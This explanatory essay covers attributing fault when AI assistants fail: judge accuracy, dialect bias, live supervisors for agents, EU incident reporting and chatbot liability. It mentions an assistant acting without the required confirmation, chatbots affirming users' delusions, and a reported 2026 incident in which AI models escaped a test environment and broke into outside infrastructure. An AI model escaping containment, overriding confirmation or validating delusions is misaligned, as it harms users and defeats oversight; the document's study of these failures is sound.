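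A duty to correct every false belief would go too far, though. It would make the assistant tiresome and perhaps less persuasive, and someone would have to decide which religious or speculative beliefs are false. A narrower rule would forbid the assistant from presenting a delusion as fact, but would require a correction only when the user sincerely asks whether the belief is true or is about to act on it. This rule would have required a correction for the user who planned to contact space agencies and for the Claude users who asked "am I crazy?"

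Fiction is hard to judge even under the narrower rule. One of the 19 users was writing a screenplay, had the chatbot play a recurring character, and developed romantic feelings for it. A loving reply in the character's voice is what a screenwriter asks for, but the same reply could mislead a user who has started to believe it. This change in belief may not show in the trace for some time. The investigator may only be able to identify the stretch between the last message that was clearly fiction and the first that clearly wasn't, and ask whether the assistant ever checked that the user still meant the conversation as fiction.

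## How often people and models assign fault correctly

People and models can misjudge whether T3 was grudging consent, or when a screenplay stopped being fiction. These mistakes are hard to count because there is no answer key for fault. Researchers can measure how often judges agree with each other or with a panel of experts, and how much the verdicts change when the users or the rules change.

### Who gets the blame when the users are real people

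Seshadri and colleagues recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to ask a retail assistant for returns, exchanges and order changes. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The researchers also ran the tasks with a language model playing the customer. They read 45 failed conversations with human customers and 45 with simulated ones, matched for difficulty, and recorded the source of each failure.

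| Source of the failure | Human participants | Simulated customers |
|---|---|---|
| User | 62.2% | 40.0% |
| Assistant | 24.5% | 48.9% |
| Both | 11.1% | 2.2% |
| Other | 2.2% | 8.9% |

A company that tested only with simulated customers would conclude that its assistant causes about half of all failures, while the share with people is about a quarter. Seshadri and colleagues attribute the difference to the ambiguity, misunderstandings and partial compliance that people bring to a conversation, and suggest that simulated customers follow their instructions more exactly.

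The samples are small. With 45 conversations, the true figure for human users could plausibly be between 48% and 75%. The researchers did the labelling themselves and don't report how often they agreed with each other. A current assistant would make fewer errors, which would raise the users' share, but it would also recover from more of the users' errors, which would lower it, so the overall effect on the split is hard to guess.

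### A "user error" meant leaving the task sheet

The human participants played customers. Each worked from a task sheet, with instructions to complete every request on it and not to make up information. The test counts a task as a success only if the shop's database ends up in one expected state and the assistant has given any required information.

One sheet asks for a shorter bamboo skateboard and says that if there are several, the participant should choose the most expensive, "because you believe price is quality". Choosing a cheaper one would be an error for a participant, but not for a real shopper. Another sheet describes someone whose card can't cover an order, and lists four requests to try in order, each only if the previous one fails. A real person could stop at any solution they liked.

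The 62.2% includes errors that only someone with a sheet can make. Real customers might make fewer errors because they know what they want and are spending their own money, or more because nobody gives them a complete list of the relevant details. An airline therefore couldn't fairly cite this figure as evidence that its customers are usually to blame.

The figure also depends on who gets the blame for ambiguity. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that handle customer support for an invented bank. In one task, the user asks which account has the highest referral bonus without naming a type of account, and many agents assume the user means credit cards. The researchers count this as the agent's failure. Unwarranted assumptions and inefficient searches together made up about 23% of the failures they analysed.

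In another task, the user claims that the bank has approved all their disputed transactions and asks for the money. The bank's system has already reported that a dispute is still under review, but many agents pay anyway. Shi and colleagues blame the agent here too, for trusting the user too much. Someone who faults whoever made the first false statement would blame the user. So two careful readers could agree on what happened in a conversation and still disagree about who was at fault.

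### When the assistant misunderstands a dialect

In the United States, Seshadri and colleagues compared White participants who mostly used Standard American English with Black participants who mostly used African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The assistant completed 50.6% of tasks for the first group and 39.4% for the second. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though that age group included only 22 AAVE speakers.

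The assistant also took the right kind of action with the wrong details, such as exchanging an item for the wrong replacement, in 39.0% of conversations with AAVE speakers and 25.2% of the others. Both groups averaged about 12.5 words per turn and 15 turns per conversation, so the AAVE speakers don't seem to have given up sooner or written less.

The researchers didn't break down their fault labels by dialect, so we can't tell how many of these failures they attributed to the speakers. A judge could blame the same wrong detail on an unclear message or on a misreading. I don't think it should count as the speaker's error if another speaker of the dialect would have understood the message. An airline that sells to the public has to expect customers to use different dialects. In a dispute, the investigator could show the message to someone who speaks the dialect. If that person also finds it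 ambiguous, the request is incomplete regardless of dialect.

Fault is easier to judge in a case from *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese version of the same family of tests. A customer gives her name as Sasaki Haruka, with the family name first, as is normal in Japan. A small model, Qwen3.5-4B, enters "Sasaki" as her first name and can't find her account. *J-tau* presents this as the model's failure, and few people would argue that the customer should have reversed her name.

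The American results don't prove that dialect caused the gap, because the two groups also differed in race and perhaps in other ways. A cleaner test would be to send the assistant the same requests in both dialects.

### How often simulated users go wrong

Simulated customers also stray from their task instructions, and several teams have measured how often. In the first four rows of the table, a serious error is one that can stop even a faultless agent from completing the task. The last two rows count failed conversations that a model judge blamed on the user.

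| Test | Model playing the user | Conversations | Serious user errors | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *τ²-Bench*, airline | GPT-4.1 | 100 | 13% | People |
| *τ²-Bench*, retail | GPT-4.1 | 50 | 12% | People |
| *τ²-Bench*, phone support | GPT-4.1 | 50 | 6% | People |
| Shi and colleagues, banking | GPT-5.2 | 194 | 2% | People |
| Yano and colleagues, retail, GLM-5.2 as agent | GLM-5.2 | 342 | 11% | GPT-5.6 Sol |
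| Yano and colleagues, retail, Qwen3.5-397B as agent | GLM-5.2 | 342 | 5% | GPT-5.6 Sol |

The lowest rate, 4 of 194 conversations, comes from a newer model following a more detailed script, so either the model or the script could explain the improvement. In the phone-support test, the simulated user operates an imitation phone, which limits what it can claim about the phone's condition. In all eight of its errors, serious or not, the simulated user ended the conversation too early.

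If harmless errors count too, the rates in *τ²-Bench* rise to 47% for the airline and 40% for retail. But 11 of the 20 retail errors broke rules about the structure of the conversation, such as the rule against calling a tool and writing a message in the same turn, which a human customer cannot break.

These audits allow a rough check on the 40% of simulated failures that Seshadri and colleagues blamed on the user. In *τ²-Bench*, GPT-4.1 failed about 26% of retail tasks as the agent. If 12% of conversations contain a user error that makes success impossible, users account for about 46% of the failures (12/26). That is close to 40%, but the 12% comes from only six conversations.

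The last two rows use the same simulated user and the same tasks, yet the judge blamed the user for 36 failures with one agent and 16 with the other. A user's measured error rate therefore depends on more than the user. One agent may have recovered from user errors that caused the other to fail, or the judge may have been inconsistent.

Sometimes neither side is at fault. Yano and colleagues found that about 10% of the original airline and retail tasks were invalid. In some, the user's instructions don't specify a payment card, so the agent has to guess which one matches the answer key. They also tried a version made almost entirely by machine translation. With GLM-5.2 as the agent, the judge attributed 54 of the agent's 86 retail failures to the test itself. Customers' names were in English in the database but in Japanese script in the conversation, so the agent couldn't find their accounts.

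Labeling failures as technical faults can also hide an agent's mistakes. The original scoring treated empty replies from the agent as infrastructure errors and left out conversations where they persisted. Qwen3.5-4B, which often returned nothing, scored 93.3% on the airline tasks under this scoring. When Yano and colleagues counted those conversations as failures, its score fell to 28.7%.

### Different rubrics for the two sides

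Nguyen, Adila and colleagues (2026), in *SEATauBench*, adapted the tests to five languages used in Southeast Asia and had a model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, label the errors on each side. Their detailed counts for the original English version show critical errors by the agent in 44% of 834 conversations and by the simulated user in 22%. (The main text gives 38% and 21%.)

Nguyen and colleagues warn that the two figures aren't directly comparable, although they seem to show that the agent is at fault twice as often. An agent's error is critical if it directly caused the failure or broke an important rule, even if the task succeeded, while a user's error is critical if it made the task harder or too easy. The judge also checks every factual detail the user gives and treats anything that doesn't follow from the user's instructions as invented.

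Suppose a simulated airline customer's instructions mention only a Saturday evening flight, but the customer adds, "I have a wedding at noon." The agent sensibly rules out the morning flights. Under this rubric, the judge could record a critical user error, even though the conversation went well and the same remark from a real customer would be useful information.

The user rubric suits its original purpose of checking whether a test conversation was valid. It becomes unfair when someone compares its results with the agent's and reads them as shares of blame. The two results aren't parts of one total, because both sides can make critical errors in the same conversation.

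### How well models find the faulty step

Most tests of model judges ask which of several cooperating AI agents caused a failure, and at which step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known collection, Who&When, with 184 labelled failures. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling them. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels and settled those by discussion, so the labels are partly a matter of opinion.

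In 2025, GPT-4o named the agent at fault correctly 53.5% of the time when it read the whole trace at once. It was best at finding the step at fault when it read the trace one step at a time, but was right only 14.2% of the time. On the short traces, reading everything at once found that step less often than random guessing (about 13% against 19%). On the longest traces, with 93 to 130 steps, every method scored close to zero.

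Newer models do much better. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on the same collection in October 2026. The collection's short traces average 9 steps and its long ones average 29.

| Judge | Right agent, short | Right step, short | Right agent, long | Right step, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
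| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 67.9% | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

The ranking means little because, judging by the percentages, there were only about 63 short traces and 28 long ones. The best judge found the faulty step in 11 of the 28 long traces, and the next best found it in 10. Stronger models have come out since and would probably score higher, but the best of these judges missed the faulty step in almost half of the short traces and three-fifths of the long ones.

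The 82.1% score for naming the agent is more impressive, but it may overstate the judge's skill because the long traces all come from one system, whose web-browsing agent made more of the decisive errors than any other agent. A judge that often names that agent will often be right. For the same reason, even the weak judges of 2025 correctly identified the most error-prone agent over the whole set of long traces. This makes model judges more useful for deciding which component to repair than for settling a single dispute. None of these scores measures how well a model chooses between a customer and an assistant.

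### Do models encode more than they report?

Zheng and colleagues also used labelled examples to train probes on seven small open models. These simple classifiers read a model's internal activity to identify the faulty step. On the short traces, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 found at most 14.3% of the faulty steps when asked directly, while a probe on the same model found 47.6%. The researchers call this difference the "knows-but-won't-say" gap.

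The researchers then tried to use the hidden information. Some parts of a model's attention mechanism tend to focus on the faulty step, and others have a strong effect on the answer. They took the step that the first group focused on most and used the second group to push the answer towards it. This raised Qwen's score to 30.2%. The method needs labelled examples to find the two groups, but it doesn't need a label for the trace it is evaluating.

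The gap between the probes and the prompted models may be overstated. The probes learned from labelled traces and the prompted models did not, so the probes may have partly learned where in a trace the experts' labels usually fall. Naagarajan and Streif showed that position alone can predict the label well in some collections, and Zheng and colleagues don't compare their probes with a rule that ignores content. They also trained two probes for every layer of each model and don't explain how they chose which results to report. If they picked the probes that scored best on the test traces, the reported scores are too high.

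We don't know whether large models have the same gap. GPT-5.6 Terra found 52.4% of the faulty steps on the short traces just by answering the question, more than any of the probes did. Testing it for hidden information would require access to its internal activity, which outsiders don't have. For now, the finding is mainly a reason not to conclude that a trace lacks the necessary information just because a model fails to name the right step.

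### Why a good judge can be wrong about the assistant

A judge can be right most of the time and still be unreliable when it blames one particular side. Suppose that the assistant is at fault in 25% of failed conversations and the user in the rest, roughly as Seshadri and colleagues found with human participants. Suppose also that the judge is right 80% of the time whoever is at fault. Out of 100 failures:

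| | Judge blames the assistant | Judge blames the user |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant at fault (25) | 20 | 5 |
| User at fault (75) | 15 | 60 |

The judge blames the assistant 35 times and is right in 20 of them, or 57%. When it blames the user, it is right in 60 of 65 cases, or 92%. In general, if the assistant is at fault in a share *p* of failures and the judge is right with probability *a*, then

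P(assistant at fault | judge blames the assistant) = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*))

With simulated customers, *p* was about 0.49, and the same judge would be right 79% of the time when it blamed the assistant. A company that checked its judge only on simulated conversations would therefore put too much trust in its verdicts against the assistant when real customers complained.

The totals are also distorted. The judge blames the assistant in 35% of cases, but the assistant is at fault in only 25%. The company can correct the total if it knows the judge's error rates. The judge blames the assistant in 80% of cases where the assistant is at fault and 20% where it isn't, so the true share is (0.35 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.25. This correction doesn't show which 15 of every 35 verdicts against the assistant were wrong.

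The 25% also depends on the labellers' standard. If that standard required the assistant to ask about missing details, some of the 75 user failures would count as the assistant's, and verdicts against the assistant would be correct more often even if the judge's accuracy stayed the same. The example also assumes that exactly one side is at fault, but Seshadri and colleagues blamed both in 11.1% of the human conversations.

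This problem mainly affects questions of judgement, such as whether T1 was too vague. A program can check almost without error whether the word "yes" came before the booking at T4. If the program is right 99% of the time, its verdicts against the assistant are right 97% of the time, even when *p* is only 25%.

### Making the verdicts more reliable

The simplest improvement is to use two judges who don't see each other's verdicts. If each is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, both will correctly blame the assistant in 16 of the 100 failures and wrongly blame it in 3. A joint verdict against the assistant is therefore right 84% of the time, compared with 57% for a single judge's. But the judges will disagree in 32 cases, which need a closer look.

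The gain shrinks if the judges tend to make the same mistakes. Two copies of one model may misread the same sentence in the same way, and if the second always gives the same verdict as the first, the figure stays at 57%. A person and a model, or two people with different backgrounds, would probably make a better pair. The judges should write down their verdicts before discussing them, because a consensus reached after discussion can hide how uncertain they were. They should also read only as far as the disputed turn when deciding who departed first, so that the argument over the $155 doesn't affect how they judge T3.

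The airline should publish the rubrics for both the customer and the assistant. Readers could then see if the judges check every detail the customer gives but trust the assistant's, or always count ambiguity against the customer. The judges can test a rule by applying it to the other side. For example, if they call a customer careless for skimming the assistant's message at T3, they should also call an assistant careless for skimming the customer's message.

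Finally, judges need the option of answering "undetermined", because some failures have no decisive step and some traces lack the evidence to identify one. A judge who has to name somebody will do so anyway. An undetermined verdict should come with a reason, such as missing records, ambiguous wording or an unclear rule, so that the airline knows what to fix. It also shouldn't count as a finding against the customer. In the rebooking case, a judge could record T3 as undetermined and still find against the assistant at T4.

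## Acting on the finding in training and oversight

A finding against the assistant at T4 is reason enough for the airline to consider a refund. To prevent another unconfirmed booking, the airline also has to decide what to change, and a change based on a wrong finding can do harm.

### What each finding calls for

| Finding | What to change | In the rebooking case |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant departed | Its tools, its confirmation step and, if the fault recurs, its training | Make the booking tool refuse any change without a recorded yes |
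| The user departed | The interface first, then a warning, a limit on the account or a transfer to a person | Show the departure time as prominently as the price |
| Both departed | The exchange itself | Replace the typed yes with a button that names the flight and the new total |
| The trace doesn't settle it | The record | Store the results of the flight search behind T2 |

An airline usually can't retrain a model it rents from a provider, and retraining tends to make a fault rarer rather than eliminate it. Requiring confirmation before a tool runs, as in Concordat, takes effect at once. The airline should still send the trace to the provider, because other operators use the same model and may have the same problem.

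If the user caused the breakdown, the response should depend on whether they meant to. A customer who overlooked "9 a.m." needs a screen that shows the time more clearly. Limiting an account makes sense when its owner repeatedly lies to get refunds. If the user and the AI keep misunderstanding each other, a person should take over from the AI, regardless of who caused the first misunderstanding.

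### When training penalises the wrong party

Companies train assistants partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many conversations, often with simulated users, and a program scores each one. Training then makes the behaviour in high-scoring conversations more likely. If the score covers the whole conversation, the assistant can lose points for the user's mistake.

How much damage this does depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose an assistant faces an impatient simulated customer and can either ask again for a yes or book at once. These invented figures show how often each choice ends with the correct booking:

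| Simulated customers | Assistant asks again | Assistant books at once |
|---|---|---|
| All follow their instructions | 95% | 85% |
| 12% spoil the task at random | 84% | 75% |
| 20% quit, against their instructions, when asked again | 76% | 85% |

Random mistakes lower both scores in the same proportion, so training still favours asking, though the assistant learns more slowly. In the last row, the mistakes happen only when the assistant asks for permission, so training would teach it to book without permission.

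Removing the conversations in which the customer broke its instructions restores the figures in the first row, but somebody has to identify those conversations. In the earlier example of a judge who is right 80% of the time, 15 of the 35 failures attributed to the assistant were the user's. Filtering also removes useful practice, since real users make mistakes and a good assistant recovers from them. It might be better to keep those conversations and compare each attempt only with others in which the user made the same mistake. Someone would have to test which method produces the better assistant.

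The opposite error is to record the assistant's fault as the user's. If a fault affects one conversation in 200, an airline's assistant that handles 10,000 conversations a day will repeat it 50 times a day until someone reviews the case again. The harm may also fall on one group. If the assistant misreads messages in African American Vernacular English and reviewers record them as unclear requests, it will go on misreading them, and those customers will look careless in the airline's statistics.

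A false finding against the assistant can spread just as widely once it is used in training. If the customer changed their mind after T4, penalising the offer at T2 could teach the assistant to question everyone about details that don't matter. Retraining is harder to undo than an airline's new confirmation button, so it should require stronger evidence, preferably from many conversations.

### Repairing a failed run with one action

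One way to check a diagnosis before acting on it is to see whether the proposed correction works. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, October 2026) bases a test on this idea. Its agents did back-office work for a simulated online shop, such as compensating customers for late deliveries. The tasks contained traps, including outdated policies and customers with the same name. A program checked the final refunds to the cent.

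A second model, the diagnoser, then read each failed run. It was told that the run had failed but not why, and it had to name one step and one replacement action. As in Shah's replays, the software restarted the run from just before that step and let the original agent finish alone. It did this five times with the replacement action and five times with the agent's original action. The second set is the placebo, which shows how often the agent would have recovered anyway.

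The score, causal repair, is the success rate with the replacement minus the success rate with the placebo. The software deletes or shortens free text in the replacement, so the diagnoser can't simply write the agent a hint.

Canale and Soulis kept only failures that an agent repeated in at least two of three fresh attempts and seldom recovered from in a replay. That left 62 runs with an average of 66 steps. The 13 diagnosers scored between +32.3 percentage points (Claude Haiku 5.5) and +51.3 (Grok 4.7). No two scores differed by a statistically significant amount after correction for the number of comparisons, and there were five runs that none of the diagnosers could repair. The Claude models ran below their highest reasoning setting, and Haiku's score rose to +47.4 when it ran at the highest.

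Acting on a wrong diagnosis can be worse than making no correction. In one run, the agent had paid the right compensation but sent an email that failed the check. Nine diagnosers replaced the email, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of its five attempts, compared with one under the placebo. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead raised a refund from €2.66 to €12.26, and all five attempts failed, although three succeeded when the agent repeated its original refund.

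Single diagnoses were also unstable. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed all 62 runs a second time, it chose the same step in only 74% of them. Agreement with other models was a weak guide too. GPT-6 Astra chose the most popular step more often than any other diagnoser but ranked eighth at repairing the runs.

### Explaining a failure and preventing one

Canale and Soulis also tested five models as live supervisors. Each supervisor saw every irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, before it happened, and could replace one action per run. The researchers mixed the 62 failing runs with 25 that were going to succeed, and didn't tell the supervisors which were which. The net score covers all 87 runs and deducts five points for each interruption.

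| Model | Repair after the event | Live repair, failing runs | False alarms in 25 good runs | Net live score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +47.1 | +45.5 | 2 | +29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Not tested | +43.5 | 3 | +27.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +32.3 | +35.5 | 1 | +21.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +37.1 | +32.9 | 8 | +19.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +45.2 | +30.6 | 3 | +18.1 |

GPT-6.1 Sol scored about 15 points lower when it had to act during the run than when it explained failures afterward, a drop unlikely to be due to chance. The other three models tested in both roles showed no clear difference. An airline therefore shouldn't choose a live supervisor by how well it explains old failures. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model that anyone can download, did about as well as the leader.

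The supervisors intervened in almost every failing run and in few of the good ones, so choosing when to intervene and what to do seems to have been harder than identifying the failing runs. Sol tended to intervene early. On failing runs, 81% of its interventions made the agent read something, such as a policy or an order, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors. The agent could then make the same mistake later, after Sol had used its only intervention.

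These results come from one simulated shop and small agents. No user took part in the conversations, so the test can't show whether a diagnoser would correctly attribute a failure to the customer or the assistant.

### The best place to intervene may not be the first error

Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips reading the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. Either making it read the policy or correcting the refund might repair the run. Their score counts either answer as correct, but they note that a study of why agents fail would still need labels for the original cause.

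The two steps call for different responses. A check at step 40 protects the money even if the agent went wrong for some other reason, but training should address the habit of skipping the policy. Similarly, a supervisor could stop the booking at T4, while a designer might add a question about the time at T2. If the designer's change prevents more disputes, that doesn't make T2 the first departure.

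The last step of a run isn't necessarily the best one to correct. When Canale and Soulis made GPT-6.1 Sol correct the last step of every run, its score fell from +45.2 to +28.1.

### When could someone have caught it?

*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares what an auditor can find before, during and after a run. In the rebooking case, an audit before T1 could have found that the booking tool works without a recorded yes. During the conversation, a monitor could have stopped T4. By T7, the airline could only explain the charges and perhaps refund them.

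Before a run, the auditor has only the agent's configuration. Zhao and colleagues used 1,187 configurations to test ways of identifying permissions an agent didn't need. Flagging every permission scored an F1 of 0.601, compared with 0.654 for a set of simple rules and 0.695 for a language model, so the more careful methods gained little. In one of the six sources, the necessary permission always came first in the list, so a rule that flagged everything after the first item got a perfect score there, whatever the permissions did.

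The methods used features such as the number of steps and how they depended on each other to predict, during a run, whether it would fail. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, none reached 0.70 on 660 customer-service runs from τ-bench, even with the finished trace. On software repairs, one method scored 0.742 after a quarter of the run, but the size of the run predicted failure about as well, because failed runs tended to be shorter. It's also impossible to tell during a live run when a quarter of it has passed. One reason for the weak results may be that these methods didn't use the content of the messages, which the supervisors in *ReplayRCA* read.

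The auditor has the most evidence after a run, but even recent models identified the decisive step in only about half of the failures. If an airline can't reliably predict or explain its failures, it has more reason to restrict the booking tool in advance.

### When a failure becomes a reportable incident

Some failures also require a report to the authorities. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act applies to providers of high-risk systems. As *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* sets out, a "serious incident" is one in which an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" any of the following:

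- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or the "reasonable likelihood" of one (SpringLex, *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, 2024). The report is normally due no later than 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but the limit is 10 days for a death and two for a serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete, with an investigation and corrections to follow (Taylor Wessing, 2025). Article 73 also requires the provider to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, so retraining the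 assistant before reporting could destroy evidence.

The duty to report depends on whether the system contributed to the harm, so a user's earlier mistake doesn't necessarily remove it. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) explains that the draft guidance also covers harm from reasonably foreseeable misuse. If a vague request to a high-risk medical system leads to dangerous advice, the vagueness of the request would be a poor reason not to report it.

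The reporting duty in Article 73 probably has little effect before December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the postponement of sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. The starting date is confusing because Article 73 itself is in Chapter IX. The rebooking dispute wouldn't be reportable even after December 2027, because $155 isn't serious harm.

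*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* identifies several gaps that affect attribution. The EU definition leaves out near misses, such as an unconfirmed booking that the customer happened to want. It is also unclear whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many, which matters if a thousand customers each lose $155. Signals of a single failure may be spread across several companies. Automated monitors also miss many incidents. In one study of AI cloud services, people reported 38.3% of the incidents.

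The reporting forms also differ in how they treat causes. The Commission's form asks what went wrong with the system and what the likely cause is. The OECD's separates direct causes from contributing factors and has categories for human error and misuse. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* proposes a form that asks first for a description without causal explanations, then for suspected factors, including "user behaviour". That order is sensible, but ticking "user behaviour" could mean that the customer lied or that they wrote "Saturday". Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* criticises the EU draft for assuming that an incident involves one agent failing once, from one cause.

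Even when an incident is clearly attributable to the AI, the law may not require a report. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to MLex (2026), no human directed the escape, so there was no user to blame. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, write that OpenAI informed the EU's AI Office and that this incident was reportable, but that future ones may not be. MLex describes a dispute over the Act's exemption for research and testing, which may not cover a model that escapes from a test.

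### Should providers classify their own incidents?

A provider that blames the user may avoid a repair, a report and some bad publicity. Under Article 73, the provider also decides, at least at first, whether its system probably caused the harm.

The practical case for letting the provider classify its own conversations is still strong. The provider has the logs and can act within hours. No regulator could read millions of conversations, and sending them all to a regulator would expose a great deal of private information. Making the provider's classifications easy to check is a better aim than handing the work to a regulator.

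A company can check its attributions by separating roles. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses a code for providers of general-purpose models. The code distinguishes owning a risk from providing assurance about it. It concerns large-scale risks, but the same division would suit ordinary failures. The team that runs the assistant could classify them, and a separate team could recheck a random sample. The sample would need to include cases filed as user error, because rechecking only the verdicts against the assistant would not reveal users blamed by mistake. In the earlier example, 5 of the judge's 65 verdicts against users were wrong, or about 8%. If the second team found that 25% of such verdicts were wrong, the company would know that its reviewers were too quick to blame users.

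An outside body should investigate the most serious cases, as in aviation. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the international rules for investigating air accidents, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Investigators still report that a pilot skipped a checklist, but other bodies decide on punishment and compensation. In the United States, pilots can also report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which doesn't regulate them. Trout and colleagues recommend a similar voluntary database for AI incidents, alongside mandatory disclosure of severe ones.

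In *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), the European Commission lists both early detection of risks and accountability among the aims of the EU's reporting system. Combining them may be reasonable when one report has to serve both, but a company that expects a penalty has less reason to be frank about its own part in an incident.

Aviation's approach won't transfer completely, because air accidents are rare enough to justify a long inquiry and a $155 dispute won't get one. The airline can still separate recording what happened from deciding on the refund. Its engineers could record that the customer didn't specify a time, that the assistant booked without confirmation and that the tool allowed it, and leave the refund to someone else.

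## What the finding means for legal liability

A court deciding who pays the $155 probably wouldn't start with the first departure. The confirmation rule that the assistant broke at T4 is the airline's instruction to its own software, and a customer usually can't sue a company for ignoring its own instructions unless the company promised to follow them. Contract law also lets people accept an offer in any words that show agreement. "Just do it" at T3 might therefore count as accepting the 9 a.m. flight, in which case the customer would owe the $80 even though the assistant broke a rule.

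The airline would find the other $75 harder to defend. At T5 the customer asked for the evening flight, and at T6 the assistant rebooked without first giving a price. Unless the ticket's conditions already set the charge, it's unclear what price the customer agreed to. So the customer's best legal argument may concern T6, although the first departure is at T4.

### What the law asks and what a trace can prove

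Most claims for harm depend on some of the following ideas.

| Idea | Meaning | What a trace can prove |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | One party must take reasonable care not to harm another. | Very little, because duties come from the law |
| Defect | A product is less safe than the law requires, because of its design, manufacture or warnings. | How the product behaved on one occasion |
| Foreseeable misuse | The maker should have expected people to use the product in this wrong way. | That the misuse happened, but not that the maker should have expected it |
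| Causation | The harm would not have happened without the conduct, and the link is close enough for the law to count it. | The order of events and what each side had read |
| Intervening act | Someone's later act is so independent that the law stops holding the earlier party responsible. | Whether the conversation gave warning of the act |
| Comparative fault | The injured person's own carelessness reduces the compensation. | What the person wrote, but not a percentage |

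Civil courts in the United States usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. In the earlier example of a judge who is right 80% of the time, 57% of the verdicts against the assistant were correct. That is more than half, but it is an average over many conversations, and a court wants evidence about the conversation in dispute.

### A chatbot's wrong answer about a refund

The best-known case about a chatbot and a customer's money also involves an airline. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. The reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt took the dispute to British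 Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal found that the airline had carelessly given Moffatt false information and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal replied that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that customers had no reason to know that one part of the site was more accurate than another.

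The customer's screenshot of the chat mattered a great deal. Moffatt sent it to Air Canada, and an employee admitted in writing that the chatbot had used "misleading words". A screenshot is easy to forge, so the case might have been much harder if the airline had disputed the wording. Air Canada relied on its official terms but didn't give the tribunal a copy of the relevant part.

The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning would make it difficult for our airline to treat the assistant as separately responsible. The rest of the decision helps the rebooking customer less, because Moffatt won over a false answer from the chatbot, whereas the offer at T2 stated the correct time and price. If the assistant had written "no extra charge" at T6 and then charged $75, the two cases would be much more alike.

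### When a customer can undo a mistake

In the United States, section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets people undo certain mistakes they make when dealing with a company's automated system. Every state except New York has adopted a version of this model law. Its official comment gives the example of a buyer who types 1,000 instead of 100 and sends the order before noticing. The buyer can cancel only if the system gave no chance to prevent or correct the error and the buyer meets the other conditions in the table.

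| Condition | First charge, $80 | Second charge, $75 |
|---|---|---|
| The customer made an error | Yes, if they wanted the evening flight all along | Doubtful, because they asked for the evening flight and got it |
| The system gave no chance to prevent or correct it | Doubtful, because T2 showed "9 a.m." and asked for a yes | Yes, because the assistant described nothing before booking |
| The customer promptly reported the error and the lack of intent to be bound | Arguably, at T5 | Arguably, at T7 |
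| The customer took reasonable steps to return what they received, and used none of it | Probably, since they gave up the morning seat | No, if they took the evening flight |

Neither charge fits well. The customer could reply that the assistant was required to get a yes before booking, and that booking without one removed the customer's chance to correct the error. That is reasonable, but the airline would point out that the customer had already read, or could have read, the departure time.

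The section is a poor fit for T6 because it covers errors by the customer, and the error in T6 was mainly the assistant's. It leaves other errors to the ordinary law of mistake and the parties' contract. A company's terms of use can't remove the customer's right to cancel, but the company can avoid most such claims by showing a clear confirmation screen. A button that shows the flight and the total would therefore protect the airline as well as the customer.

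American airlines have a further defence in the Airline Deregulation Act, which blocks many state-law claims about fares and services, though customers can still sue an airline for breaking its own contract.

### If the customer is 20% at fault

Suppose that a court treats the whole $155 as a loss from carelessness and puts 20% of the fault on the customer, who skimmed the offer at T2. The customer then recovers

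$155 × (1 − 0.20) = $124

and bears the other $31. The 20% is an assumption. No replay can produce it, because the size of a turn's effect doesn't show how careless that turn was.

The result also depends on the state. California reduces compensation in proportion to the injured person's own fault. Florida does the same for most negligence claims, but gives nothing to a person who is more than 50% at fault. North Carolina generally gives nothing to anyone whose own negligence contributed to the harm.

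| Customer's share of fault | California | Florida | North Carolina |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $124 | $124 | $0 |
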